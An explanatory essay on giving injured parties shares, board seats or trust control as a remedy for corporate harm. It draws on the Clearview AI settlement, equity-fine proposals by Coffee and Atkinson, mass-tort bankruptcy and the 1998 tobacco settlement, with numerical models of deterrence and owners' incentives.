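# Giving injured parties shares, board seats or trust control as a remedy for AI harms

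## What it means to pay injured people with a stake in the company

Clearview AI sells government agencies, mainly police forces, a search engine for faces built on billions of photographs it copied from public websites. When people in those photographs sued, Clearview could not afford to pay them, and in 2024 their lawyers agreed to take a claim on 23% of the company's value instead. A US federal appeals court set aside the approval of that deal because one group of claimants had no representative of its own, but found nothing inherently wrong with paying injured people this way (Hamilton, 2026, *In re Clearview AI*).

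Courts usually make a company that has harmed people pay them cash, stop what it was doing, or both. Giving them part of the company is rarer but not new. *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025) discusses the Clearview deal alongside stock grants to investors who had sued, a telecommunications company that landowners came to own, and the trusts that have paid asbestos victims since 1988. Lawyers call the Clearview version a future stakes settlement, meaning a class settlement that pays from the later value of a private company instead of in cash now. This can appeal to victims because a young company may be worth far more in five years than the cash it has today. Giving victims a stake might also improve the company's conduct, though that is much harder to establish. A company might take more care if hurting people meant giving up part of its ownership, and it might treat people better if its victims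 were part owners.

### Value, control and purpose

A stake in a company can include equity, control rights and restrictions on the company's purpose. Equity is a share of what the company is worth after it has paid its debts. Control rights are powers to decide or veto what the company does, through votes, board seats or a rule that management needs the holder's consent for certain decisions. A restriction on purpose limits the company's activities or aims. It can range from a court order against particular acts to a change in the company's charter, as in a public benefit company, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit.

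Ordinary shares usually carry both value and votes, but the Clearview class received only the value. As Schaack points out, its members have no votes and no influence over the business, and the company accepted no new limits on its conduct.

Landowners in an earlier case got much more control. They had sued T-Cubed, a firm that planned to lay fibre-optic cable along several thousand miles of railway beside their property. In a settlement that the same appeals court upheld in 2002, T-Cubed agreed to set up a new company, supply it with assets, and give the roughly 58,000 landowners all of its shares, including the voting rights. This gave them control of the new company but not of T-Cubed, which its existing owners kept.

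Clearview also agreed to a restriction that gave nobody a stake in the company. In 2022 it settled a separate suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, by accepting a permanent order that almost entirely barred private parties from its database.

In the tobacco settlement of 1998, four manufacturers agreed to pay 46 American states every year, in amounts that depend partly on how many cigarettes the companies sell, and to give up several kinds of marketing to young people. The states hold no shares or votes under the settlement, but their income from it rises and falls with the industry's sales, much as a shareholder's would.

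### Why owners collect last

Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes $60 million. Its shares are worth the remaining $40 million. If the company's value falls to $70 million, the lenders can still collect in full, but the shares are worth only $10 million. At $60 million or below, the shares are worthless. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* (2015), bondholders, suppliers and employees are all paid before common stockholders, who take more risk but could also gain more.

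A person with a legal claim for an injury is a creditor. Taking shares in place of the claim puts her behind all the creditors. With an established company whose assets cover its debts, that is a poor trade unless the shares come at a generous discount. With a startup it can be a sensible one, because a creditor's claim may not be worth much. Some of Clearview's lenders held security over its assets and would have been paid before the class in a bankruptcy. Hamilton thought that class members who won at trial might then have received a small fraction of what they were owed, or nothing.

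A company can pay injured people in shares without spending cash, because it can create new ones. If 100 shares exist and the company issues 25 more to an injured group, the group owns 20% of the company, and a founder who held 50 shares goes from owning 50% to 40%. This fall in the existing owners' portion is called dilution, and it is how they bear the cost of the award. An equity fine, a penalty that a company pays in new shares instead of cash, works the same way. The injured group can also be diluted later. If the company raises money by issuing new shares that make up a fifth of the enlarged total, the group's 20% shrinks to 16%. The group isn't necessarily poorer, since the new money may make the whole company more valuable, but it has less voting power if its shares carry votes.

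Limited liability protects a company's owners. A corporation exists separately from its stockholders, and as the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* guide explains, its bankruptcy puts at risk only the value of their investment in its stock, not their other property. This lets people invest in a business without risking their homes, but it also means that a company with $10 million in assets can do $500 million of harm while its owners lose at most what their shares were worth and the injured people bear the rest. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes. The retired judge who mediated the Clearview talks attested that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

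Schaack adds that lawyers who sue on behalf of large groups usually pay the costs themselves and take a percentage of whatever they recover. Nobody therefore sues a company with no money, however badly it has behaved, and the threat of litigation does nothing to restrain it. A claim on the company's later value gives the lawyers something to collect, which could expose cash-poor startups to lawsuits again.

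### Class settlements and the judge who reviews them

The suit against Clearview was a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The outcome also binds absent members unless they opt out, and most of them never follow the case. Once the lawyers on both sides agree on a settlement, they both want the judge to approve it, so neither side argues against it. For that reason, a federal judge must find a class settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate" before it takes effect. The judge must consider whether the class was adequately represented, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate given the costs and risks of going to trial, and whether the deal treats class members equitably relative to one another.

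A stake in a private company is hard to value, which makes it a poor fit for this review. Schaack quotes a handbook for federal judges that lists among its warning signs "any remedy to which you cannot confidently assign a cash value", which describes almost every future stakes settlement. She proposes that courts presume against approving these settlements unless the parties show good reason. Hamilton was less concerned, reasoning that any settlement in equity involves uncertainty and that the value can go up as well as down.

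The rule does not require a judge to consider whether the company will behave better afterwards. A class can bargain for injunctive relief, a court order to do or stop doing something, but it will normally have to give up money or time to get it, and Hamilton held that the Clearview settlement could be fair without it. On this view, whether a business like Clearview's should exist at all was a matter for legislatures. A judge can therefore properly approve a stake that does nothing for future safety, so court approval is weak evidence that the remedy improves conduct.

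### Chapter 11, and who owns the company at the end of it

Bankruptcy is the other main way for injured people to get a stake. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company keeps operating while it reorganises its debts. When it files, efforts to collect on earlier claims are automatically suspended. The company then usually proposes a plan that sorts its creditors into classes and sets out what each class will receive. Creditors who would get less than the full value of their claims vote on the plan, and a judge decides whether to confirm it.

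Companies that have injured very large numbers of people like this procedure because it can end the litigation. According to Rave (2026), in *Bankruptcy v. Multidistrict Litigation for Mass Torts*, it can force every claimant into one proceeding, cut off future claims and bind people who voted no. Class actions could not do this for asbestos, whose victims may fall ill many years after exposure. After the Supreme Court rejected two attempts at a global asbestos settlement in the 1990s, the lawyers turned to bankruptcy. The case for forcing claimants to take part is strong when a company cannot pay everyone, because otherwise the first people to win at trial would leave nothing for those who fell ill later.

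That argument does not cover a company that can pay. Johnson & Johnson, worth nearly half a trillion dollars, tried to move tens of thousands of claims over its baby powder into bankruptcy by placing the liability in a new company created to hold it. Courts dismissed the attempt three times. Scholars disagree about whether courts should ever allow such filings. *In Defense of Chapter 11 for Mass Torts* (Casey and Macey, 2023) argues that bankruptcy can solve the problem of getting claimants to act together. It also explores reforms to prevent abuse, such as giving injured people higher priority for payment and letting them propose the reorganization plan themselves. Rave accepts that a final resolution creates value, but thinks injured people will see little of it when the company is solvent, because bankruptcy takes away their control over how and when they combine their claims, which is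 their main source of bargaining power.

The order of payment in Chapter 11 largely determines who owns the company afterwards. Under the absolute priority rule, creditors, including injured people, come before shareholders. The SEC tells investors that a reorganisation plan usually cancels the old shares, and that the new ones usually go to creditors in settlement of what the company owes them. People with injury claims can therefore end up owning the company. In an ordinary settlement, by contrast, a class gets only as large a stake as the company agrees to give, and Clearview would hardly have agreed to give up a majority.

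Thousands of injured people cannot easily run a company, or even agree on how to vote their shares, so someone generally holds the stake for them. In a victims' trust, trustees hold money or shares and pay injured claimants. In the Clearview settlement, a single settlement master, a retired magistrate judge, would manage the stake for the class. Either way, the holder owes the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, which means acting in their interest and not the holder's own. Hamilton used as a guide the standard for people who manage employee benefit plans, who must show the care, skill and diligence of a prudent person familiar with such matters. The holder does not owe this duty to the public, so a trustee who gave up profit to protect strangers would have to explain how this served the people already injured, unless the terms of the trust allowed for it.

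### What the remedy is for, and how it might work

A remedy for wide harm has two aims. Compensation makes up for the losses of people already injured, and deterrence discourages this company and others from causing such harm in future. A large cash payment from a rich company can serve both, so the difference between them often goes unnoticed. A stake makes the difference clear, because the class collects more if Clearview prospers, and Clearview prospers by selling more searches of the faces whose collection prompted the suit. Public Citizen, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented two objectors, complains on its page *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* that the deal "effectively requires class members to endorse the very activity" they had called unlawful. Another class member told the court, "I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." That position is coherent, but it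 puts deterrence so far ahead of compensation that the class might have received nothing.

The tobacco settlement suggests that harm can fall despite the conflict. The states have a financial interest in cigarette sales, yet smoking fell, and Schaack attributes part of the fall to the higher prices that manufacturers charged to cover the payments. But those payments grow with each cigarette sold, so they act rather like a tax on the harmful product. A share of profits doesn't have this effect, because a company that must hand over 23% of its profit still makes the most money for everyone by doing whatever was most profitable before.

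If a stake is to change conduct, then, it has to do so in some other way, and one of the two possibilities is deterrence. Owners who expect to lose part of the company if it causes widespread harm have a reason to prevent that harm, provided they see the penalty coming and have some power over what the company does. The deterrent is the same whether the victims vote their shares, keep them or sell them immediately. Schaack thinks its strength may depend on how venture capitalists react. If they avoid startups that might have to give up equity, founders will take more care. She also thinks it could backfire, because a founder may find a distant payment in shares much less frightening than immediate bankruptcy, and so take more risks.

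The other is steering afterwards, in which the new owners use their position to change how the company behaves. This requires control rights, so the Clearview class could never have attempted it. The new owners must also want safer conduct more than the money harmful conduct would bring in, and the harm must be ongoing, meaning that the company will still cause it after the settlement. If a manufacturer stopped selling a dangerous product decades ago, its new owners have little to correct, even if many former customers are still falling ill.

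The Clearview deal can therefore provide evidence about deterrence but not about steering. Worker directors provide evidence mostly about steering, because they hold board seats but don't receive shares as a penalty. The asbestos and opioid bankruptcies changed who owned or governed whole companies, so they could in principle show either effect. Each case is worth testing for both, because a stake that victims sold at once, without steering the company, may still have deterred the owners of other companies.

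## How a penalty paid in shares deters the company

The economics of fines starts from Gary Becker's 1968 rule that the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, as Atkinson explains in *Mandatory Equity Issuances as a First-Best Solution to Punishing Corporate Misconduct* (2024). If a company does $10 million of harm and regulators have a one in four chance of catching it, the fine should be $40 million. The company then pays an average of $10 million for each such act, so it will go ahead only if the act is worth more to it than the harm it does to everyone else. When misconduct is never worth its harm, a smaller fine may be enough, because a company has no reason to offend once the expected penalty exceeds its expected gain.

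Raising a fine stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the company has. Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, gives the example of a company worth $10 million that could make $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of detection. Cancelling out the gain would take a fine of $12.5 million. But the company can't lose more than $10 million, so the crime costs it at most $800,000 on average and is worth committing. Doubling the fine would change nothing. Coffee called this the deterrence trap, and thought it would arise often because many victims of corporate crime never learn that anyone has harmed them. Nor can a court imprison a company, as it can a person who is too poor to fine.

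Courts and prosecutors also hold back from fines that a company could pay. A large cash fine may lead to layoffs, plant closures or losses for lenders, and US sentencing guidelines allow a reduction when the full amount would threaten the company's survival. Atkinson (2023), in *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure*, studied companies sentenced for federal crimes between 2002 and 2020. About a fifth of the solvent companies, and more than half of those in financial distress, had their fines reduced because of concerns about their ability to pay.

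Many worries that a larger fine would endanger a company seem to have been mistaken. In 2005 the chipmaker Hynix pleaded guilty to fixing the price of computer memory. The sentencing guidelines called for a fine of at least $268 million, but the government settled for $185 million, payable over five years without interest, arguing that a larger fine would put the company's future at risk. Hynix was short of cash at the time, but its shares were worth more than $2 billion.

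### Coffee's equity fine

Coffee's solution was to collect very large fines in shares. The court works out the cash fine that would deter the crime, then orders the company to issue new shares of that value to a fund for crime victims. Coffee (2022) restates the proposal in *Crime and the Corporation* with the example of a company worth $20 billion that is fined $4 billion. The fund must end up with a fifth of the company. If there are 100 shares, each worth $200 million, the company has to issue 25 more. Each share is then worth $160 million, so the fund holds $4 billion and the old owners keep $16 billion. The court uses the share price from before news of the crime broke, because investors expecting a fine would already have pushed the later price down.

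A cash fine of $4 billion would also leave the owners with about $16 billion, or less if losing the cash made bankruptcy more likely. A fine in shares therefore hurts the owners no more than a cash fine of the same size, and it may hurt them less. But with a fine in shares, the company keeps its cash and can go on paying its staff and lenders, so a court has less reason to hold back and can impose a larger fine.

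A company's shares are also usually worth much more than its cash, because their price includes the profits investors expect it to make in future. Coffee thought this mattered most for young companies with good prospects, little cash and little ability to borrow. A cash fine hardly threatens such companies, and Coffee suspected that some of them took legal risks for that reason. Clearview was in much the same position when it agreed to give up a share of its future value.

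An equity fine still can't take more than the shares are worth. If the company in Coffee's first example is worth $10 million, including its future profits, an 8% chance of losing every share costs its owners $800,000 on average, which is less than the $1 million gained from the crime. Fining in shares only raises Shavell's limit from what a company can pay today to the value of its owners' whole investment, though for a startup that may be a very large increase.

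Coffee expected the threat of a fine paid in shares to have much of its effect before anyone was convicted. Investors would pay less for shares in companies that looked likely to offend, and managers would tighten internal controls to bring the price back up. To strengthen the deterrent, the fine could rise with each conviction within a set period, for example from 1% of the company's shares to 5% and then 20%. One objection is that investors would shun every company in a hazardous industry, including the careful ones. Coffee replied that professional analysts already judge complicated technologies and the quality of management, and could learn to judge legal risk if enough money depended on it.

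### Atkinson's model of compulsory share issues

Atkinson's 2024 paper turns the worry about bankruptcy into a formal model. The company acts in its shareholders' interest, and events happen in this order:

1. The company starts with no debt. It can borrow, and pay the money out to its shareholders.
2. It decides how much harm to do. Harm brings it a gain, but always a smaller one than the harm itself.
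3. A prosecutor sees the harm and sets a fine. She dislikes fining the company less than the harm it did, but she also dislikes making it more likely to go bankrupt, since that would hurt employees and other bystanders.
4. The manager learns something private about how well the company's assets will do, then raises the money for the fine by borrowing or by selling new shares.
5. The assets turn out well or badly. Lenders collect first, and the company goes bankrupt if it can't pay them in full.

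If the company can choose how to pay the fine, it will generally borrow. A manager with good news doesn't want to sell shares to outsiders who don't know it and will pay too little. A loan is cheaper, because the lender gets a fixed repayment and no share of the profits. A manager with bad news also borrows, because selling shares would reveal it.

Debt makes a company more likely to go bankrupt, so the prosecutor reduces its fine. The company expects this and borrows before it offends, so that a full fine would risk bankrupting it.

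Atkinson proves three propositions about this model. First, if the prosecutor can commit in advance to a fine equal to the harm, the company does not borrow and does no harm. Second, if she can't commit and the company may pay however it likes, it borrows too much, does harm, and pays a fine smaller than the harm. In this case, a prosecutor who cares more about bystanders invites more misconduct. Third, if the law forces the company to raise the money by selling new shares, she will set the fine equal to the harm, up to the most the company can raise, even without committing in advance, and the company again has no debt and does no harm.

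A small example shows why the method of payment matters. A company owes 50, and its assets will be worth either 60 or 120, with equal odds. The court fines it 30. Suppose it borrows the money from a new lender, who is repaid after the existing ones. If the assets are worth only 60, the new lender will get back 10, so the lender will demand a repayment of 50 to break even on average. The company now owes 100 and has a 50% chance of going bankrupt.

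Suppose the company sells shares instead. After the lenders collect their 50, all the shares together will be worth 10 or 70, an average of 40, so investors will want three quarters of them in return for 30. The company still owes only 50 and survives in both cases.

| | Total debts | Old owners' value if assets are 60 | Old owners' value if assets are 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 50 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
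| Fine of 30, paid by borrowing | 100 | 0 (bankrupt) | 20 | 10 |
| Fine of 30, paid by selling shares | 50 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 10 |

The old owners lose 30 on average either way. But if the company would have to borrow to pay a fine, a prosecutor who wants no risk of bankruptcy can fine it only 10. With any more debt, it could not repay everything if its assets turned out to be worth 60. Without its earlier debts, it could have safely borrowed the full 30, so those debts reduce the fine by two thirds. If the misconduct brought in 20, which the asset values already include, the owners gain 10 overall after the reduced fine but would lose 10 after the full one.

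### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, the prosecutor always detects misconduct, and the misconduct always does more harm than good. The main result applies to fines no larger than the value of the company's shares. Atkinson argues that the penalty still deters when the harm exceeds that value, because the old owners lose everything and so can't profit from the misconduct. This works only if detection is certain. Becker's rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If regulators catch one offence in five, the fine for $4 billion of harm by Coffee's $20 billion company is $20 billion, which takes every share. If the harm were greater or detection less likely, the shares would again be worth less than the fine needed to deter the company.

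Uncertain detection gives companies another reason to borrow. A company that has borrowed heavily and paid the money out to its owners has less share value left for a court to take. In the example above, the shares would be worth 90 on average without the debts and are worth 40 with them. Compulsory share issues stop a company from using its debts to frighten the prosecutor, but its owners can still take their money out before anyone catches them.

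Atkinson relies little on the prediction about borrowing, since companies decide how much to borrow for many other reasons. Atkinson sees a more practical benefit after the misconduct, when a prosecutor who can demand payment in shares no longer has to choose between a proper fine and the employees' jobs.

There may be simpler ways to get that benefit. In the 2023 article, Atkinson says that equity fines face practical barriers and may often be unnecessary, because many companies that said they could not pay could have borrowed enough to pay in full. For companies in real financial difficulty, Atkinson proposes a cash fine with no fixed payment date. The debt would grow with interest, and the company could not pay dividends or buy back its shares until it had paid the debt. Like an equity fine, this would make shareholders wait for their money without pushing the company into default, but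 the company would not have to issue shares.

### The victims don't have to own anything

In Atkinson's model, ordinary investors buy the new shares at a fair price. The government receives the cash and might or might not pass it on to the victims. Either way, the old owners bear the whole cost through dilution.

Coffee's version puts the shares in a victims' fund, but only temporarily. The fund's trustee has a duty to diversify, which means not leaving a large part of the fund in one company, so the trustee would sell the shares and pay victims from the proceeds. The fund would also serve victims of other crimes, so the people paid need not be those this company harmed. In 1981 Coffee suggested that a large enough block of shares could let the fund choose a minority of the company's directors, while admitting there were reasons to be sceptical of such directors. In the 2022 version, Coffee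 doesn't expect the fund to run the company for long.

Deterrence therefore gives no reason to let injured people keep or vote shares. If a company's shares trade on a market, a court can dilute its owners and give the victims money. A private company's shares may have no ready buyers, in which case the victims may have to hold them.

### Who feels the loss

The most common objection is that the cost falls on people who did nothing wrong. The Law Reform Commission of New South Wales made this argument in a 2003 report, calling most shareholders innocent and impotent. *Equity fines for corporate crime*, an Australian article that argues for reviving such penalties, replies that shareholders profit when a company saves money by breaking the law, and that they accept the risk of losses when they buy shares. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the shareholders who profited may have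 sold before the crime came to light, as Coffee acknowledged in 1981. But a cash fine also reduces the value of shareholders' investments, and it may lead to job losses too. Employees are less able to spread their risk, since most have only one job while most investors own shares in several companies.

Shareholders have more power now than when the proposal first appeared. According to Coffee, by 2022 institutions such as pension and mutual funds held over 70% of the shares in large American public companies, and the three biggest asset managers alone held over 23%. Delaware law, which governs most large American corporations, usually lets holders of a majority of the shares remove the whole board by signing a document.

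Coffee also explains why they seldom use this power. A fund that owns thousands of companies loses very little when one of them pays a fine, and it competes with other funds to keep its costs down, so it has little reason to watch any company closely. This is a problem for the proposal, because spreading the loss widely makes it fair to investors but also makes them unlikely to try to prevent it. Coffee suggests that much larger penalties might change their incentives, which is possible, but nobody has tried it.

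Managers decide how a company behaves but may own little of it. Coffee argues that a penalty paid in shares still threatens their pay and their jobs. Chief executives of large American companies receive about 60% of their pay in shares and options, which fall in value when the company issues new shares. When the fund sells its block of shares, a rival could buy it as the first step in a hostile takeover, and managers fear takeovers because new owners often replace them.

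Paying managers in shares can also weaken deterrence. A manager whose bonus depends on the share price has a reason to take legal risks that raise it, and may have sold their shares and left before the company is penalized. Coffee evidently doesn't think the equity fine alone solves this problem, because his 2022 article also proposes that courts restrict incentive pay at convicted companies during probation.

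A founder who holds special voting shares can lose money to the penalty but keep control. Suppose the founder of the $20 billion company owns 30 of its 100 shares, and each of those 30 carries ten votes while the others carry one, giving the founder 81% of the votes. After the company issues 25 ordinary shares to the fund, the founder still has 76%, so no takeover can succeed without the founder's agreement. But the founder's holding has fallen in value from $6 billion to $4.8 billion. Someone with most of their wealth in one company will notice such a loss far more than an index fund would, and a founder, unlike the fund, can change how the company operates. Such a founder may be easier to deter than a scattered group of shareholders if the founder cares about money. If the founder cares about control instead, the new shares would need extra votes too. With ten votes on each of the 25, the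 founder would drop to 48% of the votes.

### Companies without a share price

To impose an equity fine of a given amount, a court needs to know what the shares are worth, which it can look up if the company is listed. The New South Wales commission thought it would be inappropriate to force outside shareholders on small family businesses. *Equity fines for corporate crime* accepts this and says the proposal was always meant for large companies whose shares trade freely.

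That leaves out many of the companies for which fines in shares would make the most difference, because young businesses with large prospects and little cash are often private. For private companies, Atkinson suggests that officials estimate the ability to pay from book value, which is assets minus debts as recorded in the accounts. Book value works reasonably well for a manufacturer with factories, but it can badly understate what a startup is worth, because most of a startup's value lies in profits it has not yet made.

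A court could avoid valuing the company by ordering it to hand over a fixed percentage of its shares, like the 23% in the Clearview settlement. But Becker's rule gives the penalty as an amount of money, so without a value for the company, nobody can tell whether 23% is too much or too little. The percentage then reflects the two sides' bargaining more than the harm.

### An untested penalty

No country appears to have enacted an equity fine. The Australian Law Reform Commission supported the idea in the 1980s, but the New South Wales report recommended against it. Coffee wrote in 2022 that nobody in the United States had taken a step towards it or was likely to.

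Scotland came closest to adopting a penalty of this kind. In 2004 an explosion at a Glasgow plastics factory killed nine people and injured 33. In 2007 the judge who fined the companies responsible said the fine did not reflect the harm done because the companies had to be kept in business. Bill Wilson, a member of the Scottish Parliament, responded with a bill that would have required listed companies to issue and sell new shares and pay the proceeds to the courts, according to SHP Online's *Equity fines mooted as fairer penalty for safety breaches*. He introduced it on 1 June 2010, and its withdrawal was announced on 25 November, according to the Scottish Parliament's page for the *Criminal Sentencing (Equity Fines) (Scotland) Bill* (2010).

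There is no direct evidence that the threat of a fine paid in shares makes companies more careful. The closest existing practice is in civil cases. Coffee noted in 1981 that companies short of cash often settle by issuing shares to the people suing them. But companies agree to these settlements because they prefer them to the alternatives, so we can learn little from them about how companies would respond to a share fine they could not refuse.

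## What a stake does to the interests of those who receive it

A penalty paid in shares can deter even if the victims sell the shares immediately. If they keep shares that carry votes, what they want also affects the company's conduct. The main objection to the remedy is that owning part of a harmful business gives people a reason to want it to grow. Objectors in the Clearview case raised it, as did critics of plans for a state-controlled successor to Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. *Governments, Citizens, and Injurious Industries* (Dagan and White, 2000) applies the objection to governments. It calls any tax on a dangerous product a "bargain with the devil", because higher sales bring in more money and injure more people.

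The objection holds for only some owners, depending on how much of the continuing harm they bear themselves.

### A model of owners who are also harmed

The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers. A company chooses an amount q of some activity, which earns a profit of 10q − q²/2 and does harm of 4q, measured in the same currency. Each extra unit adds less profit than the one before but does the same harm. If profit captures all the activity's benefits, the best amount for society is 6, because there one more unit would add 4 of profit and 4 of harm.

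Suppose one holder controls the company, receives a share s of its profit and bears a fraction b of its ongoing harm. She wants to maximize s(10q − q²/2) − 4bq. One more unit brings her s(10 − q) in profit and 4b in harm. She therefore stops where these are equal, at q = 10 − 4b/s, or at zero if that number is negative.

| Who controls the company | s | b | Chosen q | Profit | Harm | Profit minus harm |
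|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who bear none of the harm | any | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Sole owners who bear half the harm | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Owners whose shares of profit and harm match | any | same as s | 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| Owners of half the profit who bear all the harm | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 10 |

A stake makes injured people want more of the harmful activity. If they bore all the harm and got none of the profit, they would want the company to stop altogether. With half the profit they would choose an activity level of 2, and with all of it they would choose 6. This is a problem only when their share of the profit is larger than their share of the harm. When it is smaller, they are too cautious, and a bigger stake brings them closer to the level that is best for everyone. In the last row of the table, their caution is as bad for society as pure profit-seeking.

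A stake doesn't change what the company does if its holders have no votes. Suppose a class receives 23% of the profit and still bears all the harm. At q = 10 it collects 11.5 and suffers 40, a net loss of 28.5. At q = 6 it collects about 9.7 and suffers 24, a net loss of about 14.3. The class would much prefer 6 to 10, and would like zero best, since it would then lose nothing. But the people who control the company bear none of the harm, so they choose 10.

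### Which owners still bear the harm

People whose injuries are all in the past bear none of the company's future harm, so their b is zero. Someone who fell ill from a product that the company no longer sells has the same interest in its current business as any other investor, unless she cares enough about strangers to give up money for them. People who live beside a polluting factory, by contrast, will breathe whatever it emits next year. A remedy that relies on owners to steer the company therefore works only if they are still exposed to the harm and bear about as large a share of it as they receive of the profit.

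A trustee or lawyer who takes a percentage of the proceeds also has a b of zero, however strongly the class feels. The size of the percentage makes no difference in the model, since a lawyer on 1% and a sole owner both do best at q = 10. Schaack wants class lawyers to take their fee as a percentage of what the class eventually collects, so that they share the risk that the stake is worthless. This fee encourages them to bargain hard for money, but she observes that it also gives them less reason to seek limits on the company that would reduce the payout.

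Schaack also proposes that class members who dislike being part owners could sell their portion to other members. This helps the sellers, but they are likely to be the members who mind the harm most. They would still suffer it after selling, and their shares would pass to members who care about it less. If the class had votes, these sales would gradually make it more like an ordinary investor.

Schaack's best argument for giving the class a stake is that, if a company keeps harming the class as it grows, a stake pays more as the harm increases, which a fixed sum of cash cannot do. In the model, the payout does increase, but it falls behind because harm grows faster than profit. A 23% share covers about 40% of the harm at q = 6 but only 29% at q = 10.

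### A payment on every pack

The largest real-world test of the objection is the 1998 tobacco settlement, the Master Settlement Agreement. States had sued to recover what they had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The 46 states in the agreement settled for about $206 billion over the first 25 years. The other four had already settled separately for $36.8 billion.

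The payments have no end date. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*, they rise by at least 3% a year for inflation and fall when the four companies' cigarette sales drop below their 1997 level. In January 1999 a North Dakota legislator asked whether there would be no money if virtually everyone in the country quit smoking, and Heidi Heitkamp, the state's attorney general, replied, "That is right" (North Dakota Legislature, 1999).

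Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, calculate that the payments due from 2004 to 2007 were equivalent to a tax of 33 cents a pack. In the model, a company that must pay 4 for every unit it sells will choose q = 6, even though its owners bear none of the harm and the recipient has no votes. A fixed sum would have left q at 10, unless the company could not afford to pay it. But under the per-unit charge, the recipient loses 4 for every unit the company doesn't sell, and so has a reason to hope that it sells more.

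The charge also depends on how many cigarettes a company sells, not on how dangerous they are. Viscusi and Hersch point out that a company selling a completely safe cigarette would still have to pay it.

Financially, the states look like owners with a very low b. Dagan and White estimate that a smoker costs their state about $557 in extra medical spending over a lifetime, because private insurers, the federal government and smokers themselves pay most of the bills. At 33 cents a pack, someone who smokes a pack a day brings the states about $120 a year, so five years of smoking would more than cover the cost. Viscusi's own estimates suggest that smoking even saves governments money overall, since smokers die earlier and collect less in pensions. Mississippi's lawyers called this argument "ghoulish" and asked the court to exclude it. Their reaction shows that a state's officials don't always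 want what would be best for its budget.

### How the states came to protect the companies

Dagan and White thought the settlement would tie the states to the cigarette makers more closely than an ordinary tax would. A cigarette tax brings in the same amount whichever company makes the cigarettes, but the settlement money comes from particular companies, so the states would lose money if one of them failed and a newcomer took its customers. They predicted in 2000 that states, and the schools and towns that came to depend on the money, would lobby for the industry.

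The agreement already gave states a reason to keep newcomers out. If the companies that signed it lost 10% of the market to others, they could cut their payments to the states by as much as 24%. A state could avoid the cut by passing a law that charged the newcomers too, starting at about 20 cents a pack.

Many states then sold rights to part of their future tobacco payments to special authorities, which fund the purchases by issuing bonds and repay the bonds as the payments arrive. Viscusi and Hersch report that states raised $16 billion this way by 2005, mostly to fill budget gaps. Selling the payments ought to make a state less dependent on cigarette sales, because bondholders take on the risk that payments fall short. New York, however, kept that risk by promising to cover any shortfall on its $4.2 billion of bonds from general revenue.

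The dependence became obvious in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal without paying first, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, which guarantees that the winner can collect if the appeal fails. KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments* reported that the company wrote to the states that it might be unable to make its next payment of $2.6 billion. The tobacco bonds lost a fifth of their value. A lobbyist for the American Heart Association said the warning looked "like a bluff", according to Sepic (2003).

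Attorneys general who had sued the tobacco industry a few years earlier asked the court to reduce the bond. They said the $12 billion requirement threatened the "vital interests" of their states, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. They also told Philip Morris they would sue if it missed the payment. California, New York, Texas and several other states did not join them. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

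States also passed laws capping appeal bonds. California's cap is meant to "secure and protect" the settlement money, according to the state tax agency's *Laws, Regulations and Annotations* (2024). A Missouri Senate bill gave the same reason for a $50 million limit. When Florida considered a cap in 2009, supporters said it would protect the $205 million the state received each year. Opponents said it would encourage companies to drag out appeals until the people suing them ran out of money or died, according to the Partnership to End Addiction (2009).

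These laws had other justifications. A company that must post a bond for the full amount may go bankrupt before a higher court can correct a mistaken verdict. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in the 1980s after failing to avoid a bond requirement on a judgment of more than $10 billion. Rendleman, a law professor who tracked the statutes, found that the first wave of caps came from Virginia and other tobacco states, which had their own reasons to help the industry. Still, when legislators write that a law is meant to protect their settlement income, it seems fair to believe them. The caps hurt other people whom the same companies had injured, because a smaller bond left them with less security for what they might win.

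### Whether the states went soft on smoking

The states were much less protective of smoking itself. The settlement banned outdoor cigarette advertisements, branded merchandise, payments to show cigarettes in films, and cartoons in cigarette advertising. It closed the industry's two main trade associations and stopped the companies from lobbying against measures to reduce youth smoking. The states obtained these limits before they had become used to the money, so only enforcement depended on what they wanted later.

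The companies immediately raised prices by about 45 cents a pack in November 1998. In *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, Sloan and Trogdon found that prices from 1999 to 2002, after allowing for taxes, were 76 cents higher than in the early 1990s, an increase larger than the companies needed to cover the payments. Smokers therefore bore much of the cost of a settlement over harm to smokers. But Sloan and Trogdon also found, in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption* (2004), that the settlements reduced smoking mainly through these higher prices.

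Nearly one in four adults and more than one in three young people smoked in 1997. By 2007 both figures were about 20%, according to Golden, Ribisl and Perreira, in *Economic and Political Influence on Tobacco Tax Rates*. The tobacco settlement didn't cause all of that decline, since smoking had been falling for decades.

Cigarette taxes are a better test of what the states wanted, because legislatures choose them. The average state tax rose by nearly 90% between 1998 and 2002, though states that wanted to protect their settlement income might have held it down. Trogdon and Sloan (2006), in *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement*, attribute about 10 cents a pack of the increase to the litigation. They found no similar rise in beer taxes, which they used as a comparison because states had not sued brewers.

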